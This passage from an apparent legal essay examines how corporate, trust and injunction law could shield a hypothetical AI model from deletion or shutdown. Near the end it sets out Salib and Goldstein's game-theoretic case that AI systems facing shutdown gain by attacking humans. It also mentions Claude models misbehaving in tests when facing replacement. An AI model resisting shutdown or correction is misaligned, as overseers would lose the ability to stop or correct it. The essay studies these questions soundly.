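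Other critics suspect the motives behind the proposal. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the trial co-wrote the public case for it with the founder of the firm building it. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit" to that revenue. LoPucki feared a similar situation, in which a government has a financial reason to welcome companies run by software. But the draft is much stricter than the arrangement he was writing about, in which no human would be responsible.

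On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, asking for documents on what safety assessments the state had made and how far industry had been involved. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, and Meyer's office was reviewing the letter.

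Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November, when Quinn said it was still a draft. A state representative told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature wouldn't consider it until 2027. Because the bill creates a tax, it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

Argentina's government went further in May 2026, when it sent Congress a bill for a "non-human corporation" in which shareholders are optional. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version needs a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it is formed. Such a company could have no owner with the power to close it, which neither Delaware nor Brensing would allow. Whether that protected the AI system would depend on what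 the representative could do and who owned the weights.

### States that rule out AI personhood

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah are among the states that have passed laws against AI personhood. Their laws also deny personhood to animals and to parts of the natural world, such as rivers. Ohio's House Bill 469, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, concerns only AI but covers much more than those laws do.

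| Text | Status | What it does about personhood | Does it mention AI as an owner or manager? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, House Bill 720 | Law since 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | No |
| North Dakota, House Bill 1361 | Law since 2023 | Excludes AI from the state code's general definition of "person" | No |
| Utah, House Bill 249 | Law since 2024 | Government bodies may not "grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | No |
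| Ohio, House Bill 469 | Introduced in 2025 | Declares AI systems "nonsentient entities" and denies them personhood | Yes, it prohibits both |

Utah's wording is the clearest about who must obey it. It binds government bodies, so a city council couldn't do for Vesper what Toledo's voters tried to do for Lake Erie. The wording in Idaho and North Dakota would probably have the same result in court. In all three states, if Pratt based her request to become Vesper's guardian on Vesper being a person, a judge could easily reject it.

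These laws would have little effect on most of the other ways to protect Vesper. An AI system can't own property in its own name anywhere in the country, with or without such a law. A church, a charity or an LLC could still own the weights, because each is a legal person. Bayern's memberless company could own them too. Its software never becomes a person, so a ban on AI personhood doesn't apply to it.

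The three statutes don't mention directors, who generally have to be human anyway. A trust that named Vesper as its beneficiary would fail, though it probably would even without the ban. The ban wouldn't affect a purpose trust to keep Vesper running. The Fellowship's members would also keep their claims, because they sue in their own names and a state law can't take away their rights under the US Constitution or RFRA.

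Ohio's bill would close more of these routes. It would stop AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company and from owning or controlling property. It would also prevent anyone from marrying one. A purpose trust would still be possible if a human trustee made the decisions, but Bayern's company would have difficulty complying, because software would manage it and control its assets. The bill doesn't forbid people or organisations from owning and preserving AI systems, and it doesn't restrict worship. It will lapse if the legislature hasn't passed it when the session ends on 31 December 2026.

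None of these texts requires anyone to delete an AI system, and none prevents a legislature from protecting one as property. Idaho could pass something like Kurki's imaginary Robot Welfare Act, or forbid companies from erasing a model that many people rely on, without making the model a legal person. It could also repeal its ban on AI personhood, since one legislature generally can't bind the next.

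### Arguments about the bans

Claggett mainly argues that a human should be liable when an AI system does harm, and he wants Ohio to settle the question before anyone exploits the uncertainty. The ban on marriage also has a practical purpose, because a spouse can gain power over someone's money and medical care.

The concern about liability is reasonable, since a developer might well prefer its victims to sue an AI system with no money. Simply banning AI personhood doesn't address this very well. Under Delaware's plan, the AI system wouldn't be liable for anything, and the owner would still be protected because the debts would belong to the company. Ohio's bill does better by assigning responsibility to the people and companies that own, use or develop the system.

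Some supporters of limited AI personhood want it partly as a way to hold a system to account when nobody can find its owner, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes. A state with a blanket ban on AI personhood would have to amend its law before trying this, even if it wanted to give AI systems duties and no rights. That seems a fairly minor drawback for now, since lawmakers could require every system to have an identifiable owner.

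A more serious criticism is that Ohio's bill declares AI systems nonsentient, though whether any AI system can feel is a question of fact that a vote can't settle. The bill could deny personhood without taking a position on sentience, as the Idaho and Utah laws do. If researchers later found good evidence that some system could suffer, the declaration would be wrong, but a judge might still have to apply it.

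State legislatures have also used this power to grant personhood, as in laws on human embryos. Since 1986 Louisiana has treated a fertilised egg outside the body as a juridical person until it is implanted. The statute forbids intentionally destroying a viable one and lets a court appoint a curator to protect its rights. Critics object that with such laws the state uses a definition to decide a moral question on which people deeply disagree. Anyone who accepts that criticism should also be uneasy about Ohio's declaration, whatever they think about chatbots.

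Embryo law also shows that a ruling on legal status can have effects that lawmakers didn't plan for. In February 2024 Alabama's Supreme Court held that frozen embryos were children under the state's law on the wrongful death of a minor. Several fertility clinics suspended treatment, and within three weeks the legislature passed a law giving clinics immunity. Laws against AI personhood are less likely to cause similar disruption, because they mostly confirm how courts already treat AI systems.

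The comparison is more encouraging for Vesper's supporters in one respect. Louisiana's statute bans the destruction of embryos and gives them a representative who can go to court, which is nearly everything the supporters want for Vesper. It shows that an American legislature can write such a law when enough voters believe that what is in storage matters for its own sake.

If Ohio and Delaware both passed their bills, an AIC doing business in Ohio would be managed by an AI agent that Delaware recognised as its manager but Ohio did not. Ohio judges normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal management, but they might refuse to do so when their own legislature had forbidden the arrangement. An Ohio supplier with an unpaid invoice might then have to argue about whether anyone with legal authority had signed the contract.

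## Nonprofit and trust control of AI developers

Nobody can yet form a company under Delaware's AI bill, but a charity already controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a purpose trust elects most of the directors of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies adopted these arrangements so that investors wouldn't make the final decisions about how they develop AI. Someone who wants to save a model might hope that a body able to overrule investors could also stop managers from deleting it.

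### What the directors owe, and to whom

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a type of company that Delaware has allowed since 2013. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of "those materially affected" by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

A court would probably take "those" to mean people and organisations, although a supporter of Vesper could argue that the word isn't limited to persons and that deletion would affect Vesper more than anyone. A broader reading would help Vesper little, because the same statute provides that directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because the company's conduct affects them. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they need 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and shares worth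 $2 million.

The directors also have wide discretion. If they are well informed and have no personal interest in a decision, courts will uphold it unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Erasing an old model to save money would easily meet that standard.

In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but he offered so much that refusing would have breached their duties to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the price against the public's interest, which they would mostly have defined themselves.

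### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit business in 2019 and later proposed to end the nonprofit's control over that business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Delaware obtained before agreeing not to object to the recapitalization.

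OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group since October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, but its control comes from separate Class N shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), as long as the foundation holds these shares, its board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell its main assets.

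On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the foundation's board can require the company to reduce a risk. It can also halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits.

Under the agreement with California, the foundation must give the state's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission or a material reduction in its own rights. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute about it.

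Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Delaware also let all but two of the foundation's directors sit on the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to meet that limit. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had opposed the original plan, calls the outcome contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on what OpenAI first proposed. For a model facing deletion, the overlap between the two boards is probably the biggest weakness, since people who approved the deletion as company directors are unlikely to reverse it as foundation directors.

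### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, sued in 2024. He argued that he had donated to a charity and that its leaders had turned it into a business for their own benefit. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to give the foundation up to $150 billion. He also asked the court to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, and to dismantle the for-profit business. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk had set no conditions on his donations and so had no charitable trust to enforce.

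The jury never decided who was right about that. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, jurors found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

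The argument about dates could matter to anyone who gives money to keep an AI system running. According to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, OpenAI pointed out that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit business dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or that he didn't know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, when OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits.

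A donor to the Keeling Foundation could face the same problem if the foundation gradually withdrew its support for Vesper, first ending public access, then cutting the engineers and finally deleting the file. If she waited for the deletion before suing, the foundation could argue that she should have sued over the earlier cuts. She would also have to show that she had a right to enforce the gift. The Connecticut court in *Herzog* held that donors generally have no such right, and the *Musk* verdict did not settle the question.

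### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a purpose trust under Delaware's common law. The trust shares the company's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. It owns a special class of shares, Class T, but no models. These shares at first let it elect one of five directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023.

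Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic announced that the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April. The trust now holds a single Class T share, which doesn't expire and carries no claim on profits. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees themselves.

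Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven co-founders now hold, through a company they own, one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. That is enough to elect three directors, but the trust still chooses the majority of the board. The trust's power remains indirect, because the trustees choose the people who supervise the managers but do not manage the company themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's share filing denies them any authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

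When Anthropic introduced the trust, it expected the trustees to agree to most amendments, but it also let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, which votes on certain protections. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that if the Class T share passed to someone who didn't share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

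It's hard to tell who could enforce Anthropic's trust against its trustees. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) pointed out in early October that the trust agreement wasn't public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, likewise describes a trust that can block major decisions under undisclosed rules. The agreement may name an enforcer, as purpose trusts usually do. If it doesn't, an outsider who asked a court to step in would probably have to show a special interest in the trust's purpose, which would be difficult when that purpose is to benefit everyone.

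### Could either body save a model from its developer?

Suppose Northgate had Anthropic's structure when it decided to delete Vesper. The trustees couldn't order Northgate to stop. They could replace some directors and hope the new majority reversed the decision, but only if they found out in time. Loops reports that Anthropic's charter before the share sale required the company to warn the trust before certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Deleting a model isn't transferring it, so that provision wouldn't cover Vesper's deletion. It would more likely delay a manager who wanted to give an archive a copy for safekeeping.

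The larger difficulty is that both companies' missions concern humanity, and neither mentions the interests of AI systems. Delaware's attorney general describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". Northgate's trustees could argue that keeping Vesper would benefit people, because researchers could study it and its users would miss it. The English judges in *Wedgwood* reasoned about animals in a similar way. But the same purpose could also justify deleting Vesper if thieves were likely to steal its weights and misuse them. A trustee who kept Vesper for its own sake, despite a real risk to the public, would be acting against the trust.

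OpenAI's safety committee would be even less useful, since its special power is to stop releases, and it can't make the company keep an old model. Another part of the California agreement looks more promising. The company must give the foundation reasonable access to its research, models and staff, free of charge, when the foundation needs them for its mission, and the foundation's board settles disagreements about what is reasonable. The foundation could therefore ask for a retired model in order to study it. It is doubtful that the foundation could also demand that the company keep the weights in case it later asks for them, and the terms of access must preserve the value of the company's intellectual property.

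If nobody inside either company objected to a deletion, a court could consider it only if someone else had the right to sue.

| Who might sue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Can enforce the foundation's charitable purpose; California can also enforce its agreement | Probably has no special role, because the trust doesn't appear to be a charity |
| Shareholder | Can sue over the directors' balancing if the holding is large enough | The same, with $2 million of shares |
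| The controlling body | The foundation can replace the directors without suing | The trust can replace its four directors; its single share may be worth too little for a suit over balancing |
| User | Only for breach of contract or another wrong to the user | The same |
| The model | Cannot sue | Cannot sue |

Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so a group of Claude's admirers could reach the $2 million threshold with about 22,500 shares. They would get into court more easily than Joan Pratt could as Vesper's guardian. To win, they would have to show that no sensible director could have approved the deletion. They might succeed if the directors had erased the only copy of a famous model for no reason, but they would lose if the directors had acted for the usual reasons, such as cost or security.

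### Using the mission against a regulator

The directors of a body devoted to humanity's benefit might conclude that humanity needs their model and refuse to switch it off when a government tells them to.

This would fail as a legal defence. Delaware companies may pursue only lawful business, and the judge Leo Strine wrote in a 2011 case about a mining company that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A purpose trust can't authorise its trustees to break the law either. If a regulator validly ordered OpenAI to give a government laboratory a copy of a model, the foundation's safety committee might object that the laboratory was insecure. OpenAI has agreed to give the committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety, but a contract between a company and its owner can't cancel a legal duty. The committee's objection would be an argument to put to the regulator or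 a judge.

A public benefit corporation's mission matters more when the law leaves the company a choice, such as whether to appeal an order or agree to a voluntary request. An ordinary company's board would have to justify an expensive court case as good for shareholders in the long run, while a public benefit corporation's board can also argue that the case protects the public.

In 2026 Anthropic challenged the US Department of War's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The department had applied the label after the company refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's mission may help explain why it kept those limits, but the case didn't depend on its public benefit status, because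 any company can sue a government that unlawfully punishes it for what it says.

The government was in the wrong there, so the case is poor evidence that mission-bound owners resist legitimate oversight. A board that sincerely overestimates its own importance is a more plausible danger. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" really believe their work is for the good of humanity. A board like that could use every available appeal to keep a dangerous model running, and its stated purpose would be vague enough to support doing so.

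OpenAI's charitable mission also gives public officials a role in overseeing it. Senior company staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of a foundation committee must be available twice a year. The attorney general can go to court if the foundation neglects its purpose. Anthropic's trust doesn't seem to give any official a comparable role.

### Promises to keep retired models

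The strongest protection either company has offered its models is a policy Anthropic published, separate from the trust. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of future models it used heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expressed about its successors, though it didn't promise to act on them.

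Anthropic gave several reasons for the commitment. Some users value a particular model, researchers can learn from old ones, and the models might have interests of their own. Anthropic also had a safety concern, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. The commitment covers storage but not public access, because Anthropic said the cost of offering models to the public rises with the number it offers. When it restated the commitment in January 2026, in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, it made an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement. Deleting a model under a valid government order would therefore not break the promise.

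Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. It also gave the model a blog after an interview in which the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic made no general promise to do the same for later models.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a similar policy. When it retired GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman promised on social media that the company would keep that model's weights on a special hard drive to give to historians one day. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew a later model, GPT-4o, but brought it back within days because users complained. When it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, many of the same users objected. Storing the weights wouldn't have satisfied them, because they wanted to keep talking to the model.

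Musk's company xAI has published the weights of some older versions of its model, Grok. Publication protects those versions from deletion better than any promise could, but nobody could recall the weights if a version turned out to be dangerous.

### Turning a promise into a trust

Anthropic could withdraw its commitment at any time. A public statement of policy isn't normally a contract, because nobody has given the company anything in exchange for it. A customer who had relied on the statement might still ask a court to enforce it under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, or complain that the company had misled her. She would be more likely to get a refund than a court order to preserve a file.

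The commitment also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could have the weights sold like its other property, and the buyer wouldn't have made the same commitment.

Anthropic could make its commitment binding without giving anyone a copy of the files. It could sign a declaration that it now holds certain files, identified by their hashes, as trustee for the purpose of preserving them. The declaration would have to be irrevocable, name an enforcer (perhaps a university library), provide money for storage, and say what happens to the files if the company closes. The existing commitment does none of this, because it describes what Anthropic will do with its own property. Once the files were in trust, the enforcer could go to court to make the company preserve them. Creditors generally can't take property that a bankrupt company holds as trustee, so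 the files could outlast the company if it signed while solvent.

An independent trustee would be harder for Anthropic's managers to influence, but it would need very good security. Some cheaper measures would bind a developer more than a promise but less than a trust. Business customers already use escrow agreements, under which a neutral company stores a supplier's source code and releases it if the supplier fails. A developer could make a similar contract with an archive, which could then sue if the developer stopped supplying copies. Anthropic could also amend its charter to require the Long-Term Benefit Trust's consent before anyone deletes a released model. The trustees would still have to base their decision on what benefits humanity, and shareholders could later vote to remove the rule.

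Each of these would take away a choice the developer might want to keep. A company that discovered spies in its network might decide that it was safest to erase every copy of an old model. Anthropic could do that under its present policy and explain itself afterwards, but under an irrevocable trust it would need an exception in the deed or a judge's permission, which might take weeks.

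## Consequences for shutdown and government oversight

How far a legal claim interferes with shutdown depends on whether someone is retiring a service, deleting the weights, withdrawing the model on government orders, or halting it in an emergency. An operator may have less than a minute to stop a malfunctioning system, while a judge deciding whether a developer may erase a model normally hears both sides, which can take weeks.

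### Court orders before the trial

A full lawsuit can last for years, so anyone trying to save Vesper would first ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that binds the other side until the case ends. The test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). Environmental groups sued the US Navy because they believed its sonar exercises off California were injuring whales. A trial judge told the Navy to switch off the sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the Supreme Court lifted that restriction. It held that plaintiffs must show four things:

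1. They are likely to win the case.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardship favours them.
4. The order is in the public interest.

The groups lost on the last two points because the Court thought the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed their interest in watching and studying whales.

The Fellowship could easily show irreparable harm, because nobody can restore deleted weights without another copy. Courts also treat even a brief loss of religious freedom as irreparable. The members would find it much harder to show that they were likely to win, since they have no religious-liberty claim against a private company. As in *Winter*, the judge would consider the harm to the people suing, not whether Vesper itself could suffer.

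If Northgate planned to delete Vesper that evening, the members could ask for a temporary restraining order. A federal judge can grant one within hours, sometimes without hearing from Northgate. An order granted that way expires within 14 days, unless the judge extends it for up to another 14 or Northgate agrees to a longer extension. The judge can also make the plaintiffs put up money to cover Northgate's losses in case the order was a mistake. The sum might be small if Northgate only has to keep a stored file, but it could be more than the Fellowship can raise if Northgate has to keep a large service running.

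Delay can matter more than who finally wins. If the judge refuses the order and Northgate deletes Vesper the same day, the members can't get it back by winning later. If the judge grants the order, they may have another year with Vesper even if they eventually lose. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked the transfer of Oak Flat the day before it was due, which gave opponents about seven months before they lost in March 2026. In the sacramental tea case, customs inspectors seized the shipment in 1999, and the Supreme Court didn't rule until 2006, and then only on a preliminary injunction.

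### Four ways to stop a model

| Act | Who could best sue | Claim | Strongest order a court might realistically give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer retires a service | A customer with a fixed-term contract | Breach of contract | Keep serving that customer until the contract ends |
| A developer deletes weights | A trust's enforcer, an archive with a contract, or someone suing over harm the model did | Breach of trust or contract, or the duty to preserve evidence | Keep a copy |
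| A government orders a model withdrawn | The developer, or worshippers if the order is federal | The agency exceeded its powers, or violated the Constitution or RFRA | Suspend the order for the people who sued |
| An operator halts a running system | A trust's enforcer or a customer | Breach of trust or contract | Restart the system, after a hearing |

**Retiring a service.** Most consumer contracts let a company end a service when it likes. A business that had paid for access to Vesper until 2030 would have a better claim, but a court would usually award it money, because judges are reluctant to order a company to continue an activity that the court would have to supervise. There are exceptions. In *Laclede Gas Co. v. Amoco Oil Co.* (1975), a federal appeals court ordered Amoco to keep supplying propane under a long-term contract because the buyer probably couldn't find another supply on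 similar terms. A customer that had built its whole product around Vesper could make the same argument, though Northgate would point to the other chatbots on the market.

**Deleting weights.** An enforcer has the clearest case against deletion if Northgate holds the weights in a trust whose deed forbids it. Someone suing Northgate over harm that Vesper did might also be able to prevent deletion, at least until the case ends, because parties to a lawsuit have to preserve relevant evidence. That person may have a better chance of saving the weights than someone who worships Vesper. In 2025 a judge handling copyright claims by the *New York Times* and others ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and the order lasted several months. A family that blamed Vesper for a death could ask the court to preserve the version that had talked to the victim.

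On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). A 19-day dispute can easily end before a court rules on a preliminary injunction.

The federal export-control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. A developer could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers. The Fellowship might also have a claim under RFRA, but the government could well pass the compelling-interest test, because judges tend to defer to officials on national security.

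Even a successful claim might not put the model back on the market. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably can't issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. A judge could therefore suspend the order for the Fellowship's few hundred members and leave it in force for everyone else. The government could also ask a higher court to pause the injunction, and that court might rule within days.

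An agency doesn't always have to hold a hearing before it acts. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The Supreme Court held that they could do so before a hearing, because the owner could sue for damages afterwards if they were wrong. That reasoning would support an urgent order against a dangerous model. But damages wouldn't let the owner of a unique model buy another one, so a judge might ask why the weights had to be destroyed rather than sealed.

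**Halting a running system.** OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. No court can consider a request in that time, so a judge could only forbid halts in advance or deal with the consequences later. The judge could order the operator to restart the system, but any unsaved working state would be gone. An advance ban would be far more disruptive, and *Winter* suggests that a plaintiff would struggle to show that it was in the public interest.

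### Would a church have to follow the AI safety laws?

The main American laws on advanced AI were written for large developers, so they would probably not apply to the Fellowship or the Keeling Foundation if either held Vesper's weights.

| Law | Computing threshold | Revenue threshold for the main duties | Would it cover a foundation that only runs a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Training that took more than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | No |
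| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | The same | Almost certainly not |
| EU AI Act | Presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations | None | Possibly, if it offers the model in Europe |

SB 53 applies to whoever trained the model. Developers below the revenue threshold still have some duties, such as reporting serious safety incidents, but the foundation wouldn't have them because it didn't train Vesper. Retraining Vesper a little wouldn't bring the foundation under the law, because it would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations itself. Northgate would still have to report incidents involving its own models, though it might argue that the foundation's copy was no longer one of them.

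Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, anyone who received all the intellectual property rights in a covered model would have taken over the developer's duties. But with a $500 million revenue threshold, even that rule would cover almost no churches or foundations.

Neither state's law gives officials the power to shut Vesper down, so neither state would lose that power. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Officials would lose information, however. The foundation wouldn't have to publish a safety plan, and neither law would clearly require it to tell anyone if the weights were stolen from its office.

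The European Union's law depends less on size. It covers anyone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name, even free of charge. If Northgate had already released Vesper in Europe, it would normally remain the responsible provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the foundation would take over that role if it retrained Vesper using more than a third of the original computing power. The foundation could also argue that the law didn't apply because it wasn't engaged in commercial activity. That argument would be more convincing from a church with a private chapel than from a charity selling subscriptions. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for most churches would be €15 million.

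### Who would answer for the harm?

AI companies have already tried several ways to avoid liability for what their chatbots tell people. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after months of talking to its chatbot. The company argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words, and that product-liability law didn't apply because the company offered a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted neither argument and let the case continue. When the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his suicide, the company also invoked the First Amendment and pointed out that it offered ChatGPT "as is". Stanger and Schneier conclude that people have to answer for the machines they build.

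A church might have defences that these companies don't. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. If a member of the Fellowship died after seeking spiritual guidance from Vesper, the Fellowship would rely on that case. The family could answer that *Nally* was about human counsellors and that their own claim was about a defective product.

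The family might also find little money to collect. Directors of a nonprofit generally aren't liable for its debts, and some states still limit claims against charities. Massachusetts caps most claims arising from a charity's charitable work at $20,000. The family could sue Northgate too, but Northgate would blame whatever the Fellowship had changed since receiving the weights. A legislature could deal with this by requiring anyone who runs a powerful model to carry insurance, whether or not they trained it or make a profit.

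### Salib and Goldstein's game

Legal protection could also change how an AI system behaves when people try to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that giving AI systems certain rights would make humans safer. Their argument concerns future systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, can reason strategically, and have some chance of winning a fight with humans. It doesn't depend on whether those systems are conscious.

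They use game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the simplest version, AI systems and humans each decide whether to attack or ignore the other side. For humans, an attack includes shutting down or retraining the AI systems. In each cell below, the first number is what the AI side gets and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
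|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein think current law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. An AI system is property that its owner may delete, so it has nothing to lose by resisting, and threatening to punish it would add no deterrent. In the dilemma, each side can attack or ignore the other. If humans attack, the AI side gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for it whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

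Vesper's supporters want something close to a right not to be needlessly switched off, deleted or given new goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that this right wouldn't be reliable on its own. In their example, humans can still exploit AI systems by making them work, but have to treat them somewhat better than before. An AI system that obeys then gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. This arrangement is stable because the AI system would get only 1,000 by attacking, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

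But this peace can hold only if the two sides have more than 4,000 to share. In the example they have 5,000. The AI side will attack unless it gets more than 1,000. Humans will exploit the AI side unless they keep more than 3,000, and being exploited would give it a reason to attack. Humans would also be tempted to take the right back, since every gain for the AI side leaves them with less. If humans expected AI systems to become stronger, they would have a reason to attack early.

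Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs such as deliberate destruction. Trade leaves both sides better off, so humans would have less reason to take these rights away. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If nobody can enforce the deal, a party that takes the goods and gives nothing in return gets a payoff of 5 and the other gets 0, so neither side is willing to trade. If a court will enforce it, a party gets 3 for keeping the bargain and 2 for cheating.

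Each side gains three from a trade, much less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly and attack only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have from a successful attack.

This calculation treats a trade years from now as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* of the one before it, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is greater than 0.9994. If the two sides trade daily, peace is the better choice as long as they discount the future by less than about 20% a year. If they trade once a year, an annual discount of 0.06% is enough to make attacking more attractive. The argument therefore works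 best for AI systems that trade very often and expect to keep trading for a long time.

Each side also has to trust the other. Even with contracts, an AI system that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. If peaceful trade would eventually be worth 10,000 to each side, the AI system would do better to cooperate if it thought there was more than a one-in-six chance that humans would too. If trade were worth only 5,001, the system would have to be about 99.9% sure. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still possible, but think that granting the rights would help by showing that humans intended to cooperate.

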